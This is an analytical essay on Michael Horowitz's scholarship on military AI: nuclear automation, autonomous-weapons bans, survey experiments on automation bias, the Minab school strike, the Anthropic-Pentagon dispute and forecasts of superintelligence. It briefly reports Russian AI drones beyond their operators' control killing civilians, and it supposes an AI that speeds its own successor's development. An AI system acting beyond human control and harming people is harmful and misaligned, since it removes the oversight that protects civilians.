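None of these systems used machine learning, and it might not have helped Petrov, because nobody has data on real nuclear attacks to train a warning algorithm. The authors suggest a simpler improvement, having the screen report what the satellite measured. Petrov's screen showed "launch," though the satellite had only detected a flash of light.

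Perimeter complicates the argument, because its automation may have been meant to calm a crisis. The Soviets kept it secret, so it could not deter the Americans. According to former Soviet officers, its purpose was to reassure their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. But the system could also make an accident more catastrophic.

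Uncrewed nuclear bombers or submarines appeal to an insecure country for similar reasons. B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80, and a bomber in the air is harder to destroy in a surprise attack. But uncrewed vehicles have nobody aboard to stop a hijacking or deal with a malfunction. The paper's main example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American missile defenses. At its reported top speed, it would take more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments might be negotiating an end to the war while the torpedo was still on its way.

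Horowitz and his co-authors doubt that AI and drones would enable conventional forces to find and threaten every nuclear-armed mobile missile and submarine. An attacker would have to track all of them at once and strike before they moved, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. Governments might still believe that their weapons had become vulnerable and raise alert levels in response.

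Russia's interest in Poseidon fits the theory well, but the rest of the evidence is thin. The United States, which Horowitz and his co-authors regard as confident in its ability to retaliate, also automated part of its command system. From 1968 it had a network that, once a person had activated it, could transmit a launch order even if an attack then destroyed the command centers. Analysts also risk circular reasoning if they infer that a country felt insecure because it automated. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that it was hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. His prediction is still specific enough to test. North Korea and Pakistan should be more tempted to automate than the United States, and the danger should be greatest when enthusiasm leads militaries to deploy algorithms before researchers have fixed their safety problems.

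As an official in 2024, Horowitz defended the US commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France had made a joint statement on the subject in 2022. In November 2024, three months after Horowitz left the Pentagon, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. His list does not include Russia, North Korea or Pakistan, which under his theory are the countries most tempted to use it.

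Horowitz's own historical cases also show that a commitment to keep humans in the loop guarantees little. Petrov and the Patriot crews were all in the loop, but only Petrov doubted the machine. The commitment therefore needs people with the time, training and information to disagree with the machine.

### Whether to ban the weapons

One possible response to concerns about machine speed is to ban autonomous weapons. In *Speed Kills* (2016), Altmann and Sauer had already treated speed as a reason to "hit the brakes." Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars critical of these weapons. Horowitz shares much of their concern but prefers other remedies.

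Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, considers whether autonomous weapons can operate effectively, whether people can remain accountable for what the weapons do, and whether letting machines make life-and-death decisions undermines human dignity. The first two worries depend on the weapon and the military that uses it. A reliable weapon with a clearly responsible commander, as Horowitz's standard of human judgment requires, would address both. The dignity objection would still rule out such a weapon, even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. People who hold this view need to explain why death by an autonomous weapon is worse than death by an artillery shell that nobody aimed at the victim. They can answer that a shell does not choose among people, but this answer is stronger for weapons that target people than for those that target missiles or submarines.

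A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or destroy stocks of mines, but they cannot tell from the outside how a drone's software will behave. The Altius drone's appearance, for example, would not show whether its owner required an operator to approve each attack. Even if inspectors read the code, the owner could change it afterward.

Not every ban needs verification. Most countries have accepted the prohibition in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining, and a skeptic would expect similar cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons. Another difficulty is political. In lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2021), Horowitz wrote that supporters of a ban were generally smaller countries without major militaries. A treaty among them might create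 a norm, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

### "Killer robots" and the public conscience

Supporters of a treaty also appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Convention that invokes the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific law covers a weapon. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, found in a 2013 survey that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In a survey experiment published in 2016, Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was.

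Horowitz surveyed a convenience sample of Americans, who were easy to recruit but may not represent the whole country. Among those asked a question similar to Carpenter's without further context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a lecture that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already developing the technology. In 2016, he concluded that it was too early to claim that public opposition meant these weapons violated the Martens Clause.

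In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had tested arguments for the weapons but none against them, such as civilian deaths or robots that run out of control. Her deepest objection was that a conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a rule would be useful. Some Americans accept torture when told in a survey that it will stop a bomb, but that does not make torture acceptable to the public conscience. She also pointed out that 50% of respondents still opposed autonomous weapons after favorable prompts. That figure is slightly above the 48% baseline, and she does not say which prompt it followed, so it cannot show how much opinion moved.

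Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He said he had used favorable prompts because Carpenter had already shown that the public started out opposed. If opposition had survived those prompts, the case that the public rejects these weapons would have been especially strong. He expected unfavorable prompts to increase opposition, and said his study neither supported nor opposed a ban.

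Peter Asaro of ICRAC had raised a related problem a year earlier, after Horowitz presented survey results at a UN meeting in Geneva. Asaro (2015), in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, said that the survey questions mixed people's wish to protect their troops with their opinion of the weapons. He cited a survey in several countries by the Open Roboethics Initiative, in which the main reason for rejecting autonomous weapons was that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, and the strongest reason for supporting them was to save one's own soldiers.

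The experiment weakens the claim that the public has already made up its mind, but it weakens any claim of public support just as much, because opinions that shift with one sentence of context could shift back. It does not rule out moral opposition, since someone can think it wrong for a machine to kill and still care more about saving soldiers. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, later suggested that doubts about whether the weapons work may explain public attitudes as much as moral qualms do. The experiment also sampled only Americans, so it cannot show what people elsewhere think. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that existing experiments rely almost entirely on US respondents, and describes a new one that adds Brazil, Germany and China.

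### Confidence-building measures

Horowitz's preferred alternative is the confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to lower the risk of unintended conflict. The idea comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed it as a model for AI, and in a 2021 article Horowitz and Kahn urged the United States to take the lead. The 2021 paper with Scharre contains the most detailed list:

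- Countries could promote norms for military AI, agree on a code of conduct, and hold talks between their militaries or, unofficially, between academics.
- They could stress the importance of testing in public, explain how they test, develop common standards and share civilian research on AI safety.
- They could agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, mark the systems to show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of certain areas.
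- Nuclear powers could promise human control over every launch decision and give up uncrewed submarines and aircraft armed with nuclear weapons.

Rules for encounters would help most in the crisis at the reef. Horowitz and Scharre model them on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous maneuvers by their ships and arranged regular consultations. One possible rule is that an autonomous vessel may fire only after being fired on. Under that rule, A's boat would have left the drifting supply ship alone, and a hotline would have let A explain any mistake. Such a rule also avoids much of the verification problem, because other countries can watch what a boat does without reading its code.

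Still, countries may break the rules when they gain from doing so. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. More recently, Indian and Chinese troops fought on their border in 2020 despite agreements between the two countries, but they mostly avoided firearms, as the agreements required, which probably saved lives. Incidents between American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued despite agreements from 1998 and 2014. Helping an adversary test its weapons has a different drawback, since better testing will also give it better weapons.

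Human Rights Watch (2015) told the UN meeting in Geneva that transparency, weapons reviews and best practices were desirable but "clearly not nearly enough," and that only a complete ban would do. The two sides are partly addressing different dangers. Confidence-building measures can make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but they don't address the objection to a machine killing people on purpose.

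### The Political Declaration

The US government put part of this approach into practice with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and Horowitz promoted as an official. Countries that endorse it say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and train the people who use it. They also say they will define what each system is for, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, but the declaration covers military AI in general. The first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

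The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections or penalties, which made it easier to sign. By January 2024, 51 countries had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The total had reached 60 by spring 2026, according to Horowitz. He considers the declaration a confidence-building measure and a start on shared norms. It probably helps most with countries that want to use AI responsibly but lack procedures for doing so. It offers much less protection in a crisis between the United States and China, and Horowitz would still like those two countries to reach an agreement on autonomous incidents. The idea has had at least one supporter in the Chinese military, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, who in 2020 called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and gave the 1972 naval agreement as an example.

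Horowitz also sits on the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international group of experts. Its 2025 guidance report, *Responsible by Design*, recommends that militaries build legal and ethical responsibility into AI systems from the design stage onward.

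## Over-trust in AI, language models in weapons and the race for superintelligence

Most of the agreements Horowitz favors concern what weapons do after release. But in the March 2026 interview with Schneider, he said he worried less about a rogue swarm of drones than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its advice too much.

The advice comes from decision-support systems. This software gathers and interprets information for commanders and may recommend actions, but it does not fire weapons. Horowitz's example is the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines classified and public sources into a picture of the enemy's forces. He expects it to recommend increasingly specific courses of action.

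He reasons that weapons are subject to several checks. Troops whose lives depend on a weapon want it to be reliable, and the Pentagon tests it before they get it. They also train with it and follow standard procedures, and whoever activates a swarm has to answer for the result. A general or a defense secretary reading a dashboard may face none of these checks. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover dashboards either, because it applies only to weapons.

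Decision-support systems also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite an exercise by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Horowitz made this ranking for the United States and allowed that other militaries might be less careful. In 2025 he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that autocratic governments have more reason to take humans out of the process because they don't trust their own people. Russia provided an example on July 6, 2026. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), Russian drones beyond their operators' control used AI to search for fuel canisters near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and one miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. American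 checks can weaken too, as the cuts to the Pentagon's testing oversight show.

### The aircraft experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. To find out who is prone to it, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples represented only city dwellers.

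Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds, and part or all of a distinguishing feature was hidden. After each answer, a supposed teammate recommended an identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

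The experiment randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In addition to these eight conditions, there was a ninth in which participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI. Two-fifths of the score was for familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard or read about AI. Another two-fifths was for experience, such as programming or knowingly using AI applications. The last fifth was for two quiz questions, and only 25 people got both right.

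Across all the conditions with advice, people switched 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated probability of switching rose with background and then fell:

| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this shape from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it. Those who know a little have seen it succeed but don't yet know how it fails, while experts understand both its successes and its failures. If that is right, Horowitz's warning about "uninformed" leaders needs adjusting, because a general who has watched a few impressive demonstrations may be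 more dangerous than one who knows nothing about AI.

People who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People were also more willing to switch when the advice came with a description of extensive testing, though for AI advice this mainly affected those who already trusted AI more than average.

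But people could switch without over-trusting AI. The advice was right as often as it was wrong, so the curve measures how much they relied on AI, not how often it misled them. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so it would have been sensible for many of them to defer to a teammate who had finished training. The fall at the top of the curve also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about a third of the maximum.

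### The same test at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the military here because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently. In the next study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They found a difference between the cadets and 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

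In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in it and skill in the practice rounds. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the teammate had finished testing as when testing was incomplete, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

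Kahn and colleagues think training probably explains the gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets, and all of them studied in the United States, while the comparison group came from the public in nine countries. The comparison group also took the test earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task stayed the same, but three years of using tools that produce false information could have made the cadets more cautious.

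Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion, the opposite error. This figure is probably much too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included, so people who already had the right answer and kept it seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice. Under-trust can still kill, though. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

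Neither experiment tested senior leaders, and participants faced no consequences for wrong answers. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists stress and organizational pressure among the factors that make commanders' decisions less reliable, and a seven-second timer reproduces little of either. Horowitz's claim about senior leaders therefore depends on his argument about missing checks. The cadets' results give the claim some indirect support, because if training does protect people from over-trust, leaders without it are more vulnerable.

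### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven software had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

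The reported causes have different implications for Horowitz's claim. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military site, the software could have worked perfectly, and a person reading the same entry could have made the same mistake. Planners working without AI made a similar mistake in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after they relied on outdated maps. If officers dismissed a colleague's warning, it was a command failure. It was automation bias only if someone accepted Maven's output despite having good reason to doubt it.

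Commanders might also have demanded so many targets that nobody had time to question them. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the problem is the organization, not the operator's psychology. Training individuals would then do little good.

The public evidence does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, who reviewed it, or how long they had. If anyone relied too much on AI, it may have been targeting staff rather than the senior leaders Horowitz had in mind. If the reports are right, Minab supports his view that AI can do more harm by advising people than by firing weapons. It does not yet show that over-trust in AI is worst among senior leaders.

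Speed is a problem even if software makes mistakes no more often per target than people do. Suppose one target file in 500 is wrong. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days, while a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about two a day. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that people should ask whether military AI is leading to a more violent future, not only how to make it comply with the law. Horowitz's focus on calibrated trust leaves that question open, because well-calibrated officers could still use the time they save to attack more targets.

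### Anthropic and "fully autonomous weapons"

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's large language model, Claude, at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already openly in dispute when the war began.

In contract talks, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or "fully autonomous weapons," while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use," according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On March 4 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations. Anthropic sued five days later. Rosen (2026), who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, called the designation unprecedented for an American company. CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026) notes that OpenAI,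 meanwhile, made its own deal with the Pentagon.

Horowitz found Anthropic's position reasonable but objected to its wording, because "fully autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. The phrase might include the Phalanx, a ship-defense gun that has been in use for decades, or it might include only a machine that can start a war on its own. A company that wants a contract to forbid such weapons needs to define them.

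Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026) that today's AI was "nowhere near reliable enough" for such weapons and had a basic unpredictability that nobody had solved. Horowitz thought this technical judgment was probably right about language models, and doubted that a weapon using one would pass the Pentagon's own review. Testers can check an image classifier trained only to find Russian tanks because its job is narrow, but it is much less clear how to test a language model for a task where mistakes kill people.

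Horowitz called the fight needless because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for weapons run by language models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has since said the dispute followed a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The two sides were therefore arguing about a real program, though Michael's account does not establish that anyone wanted Claude to choose targets.

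### Can a model in the cloud run a weapon?

One proposed compromise was to provide Claude only through the cloud, so it would run in data centers and never on a weapon itself. Horowitz was fairly sympathetic. He reasoned that an autonomous weapon must work without human intervention and that effective ones generally won't have a data link, so a model that needs a link can't run them.

For a drone under heavy jamming, keeping Claude in the cloud would be a real technical barrier, stronger than a promise in a contract. Once the link fails, the model in the data center can't receive the drone's sensor data or steer it.

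But Horowitz went further and said that, without continuous human oversight, such a weapon has no cloud access "by definition." The Pentagon's definition concerns human intervention and does not mention connectivity. A drone over an area without jamming could send its pictures to a data center, where a model could pick a target and send back an order to attack. No human would have intervened, so the weapon would be autonomous. Missile defense is an even better counterexample, because its sensors and interceptors depend on networks that the defender works hard to protect. A language model might be too slow to guide an interceptor, but that limit is unrelated to where the model runs.

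A cloud model could also do its work before launch. It might sort through intelligence overnight and list 300 targets. An officer could approve the list in the morning, and simple drones could attack the targets after losing contact. Claude would have done much of the target selection without running any weapon. The restriction would leave it in the advisory role where Horowitz thinks over-trust is most dangerous.

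He was right to limit the argument to current technology. Developers can already run smaller language models on ordinary computers, so a company that wants to keep its models out of weapons will eventually need to restrict how customers use them as well as where they run.

### Whether superintelligence is close

The same companies say they are building something far more powerful. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs, Horowitz and Kahn forecast that superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, was unlikely to arrive soon. They also argued that pursuing it could make the United States lose ground to countries that make better use of the AI they already have.

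On the forecast, they pointed out that researchers could not agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human cognition, so nobody knew where the race would end. They saw OpenAI's GPT-5, then new, as a normal advance. The best models still reasoned shallowly, handled unfamiliar problems badly, lacked long-term memory and made things up. Electricity and the combustion engine had taken decades to transform economies, and no single country had kept the benefits to itself.

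The evidence about models is outdated. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Some forecasters now think AI could surpass top experts at almost everything by about 2028. They could be wrong, and work in mathematics and software is unusually easy to check, so AI's success there may not carry over to open-ended work. Even so, the weaknesses of 2025's models are not a good enough reason to think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon.

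Horowitz repeated the essay's argument to the Council on Foreign Relations about six weeks after it appeared, and does not seem to have revised it since. He sounded less certain in an earlier interview, Schneider's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, where he said that Amodei's faster forecast was not necessarily wrong and bet that militaries were underestimating how quickly AI would advance. Perry World House also commissioned papers with RAND, a research organization, for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), so he has studied the consequences despite his doubts about the timing.

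People who expect a decisive race have a good answer to his historical examples. Unlike electricity, an AI that does AI research could help build its own successor. A lead of a few months might then keep growing until nobody could catch up. Such an AI could also speed up adoption by writing the software and reorganizing the paperwork that now take years. People can believe this without wanting to race. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that has warned of dire outcomes from AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

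Horowitz replies that rivals can usually follow. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published in spring 2026. That is good evidence about the past, but most of it comes from before AI was doing much AI research.

Horowitz's Penn colleague Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even a country that reached AGI first would gain less than people expect. He notes that a rival could still retaliate with hidden nuclear weapons, that enemies would adapt to new tactics, and that a force that kept losing drones could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. These limits seem likely to hold for an AI somewhat better than the best generals, but are less certain for one that could find the hidden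 weapons or redesign the factories.

### Whether the race slows adoption

The essay's claim about adoption could be true even if superintelligence arrives next year. Plenty of evidence suggests that the United States adopts military technology slowly. Horowitz told Schneider that moving about 0.05% of the defense budget to the Replicator drone program took more than 40 briefings to Congress. He and Kahn also cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached production. China, by contrast, aims for widespread use of AI across its industries by 2027.

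None of this shows that the pursuit of superintelligence is the cause. Congress's budget rules and the Pentagon's attachment to expensive aircraft and ships are much older than Washington's interest in AGI, and private investors fund most frontier AI research. Horowitz and Kahn themselves write that some of the best policies for using AI today would also bring more advanced systems sooner. The tradeoff would be sharper if the government put its own money and staff into a crash program, such as the effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project that a congressional commission called for in 2024.

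So far the race has also produced technology for the military to adopt. If the reports about Maven are right, within months of the essay's publication the military was using a frontier language model to help run a war. The Pentagon then barred itself from using that model because of a contract dispute, not because of overspending on superintelligence.
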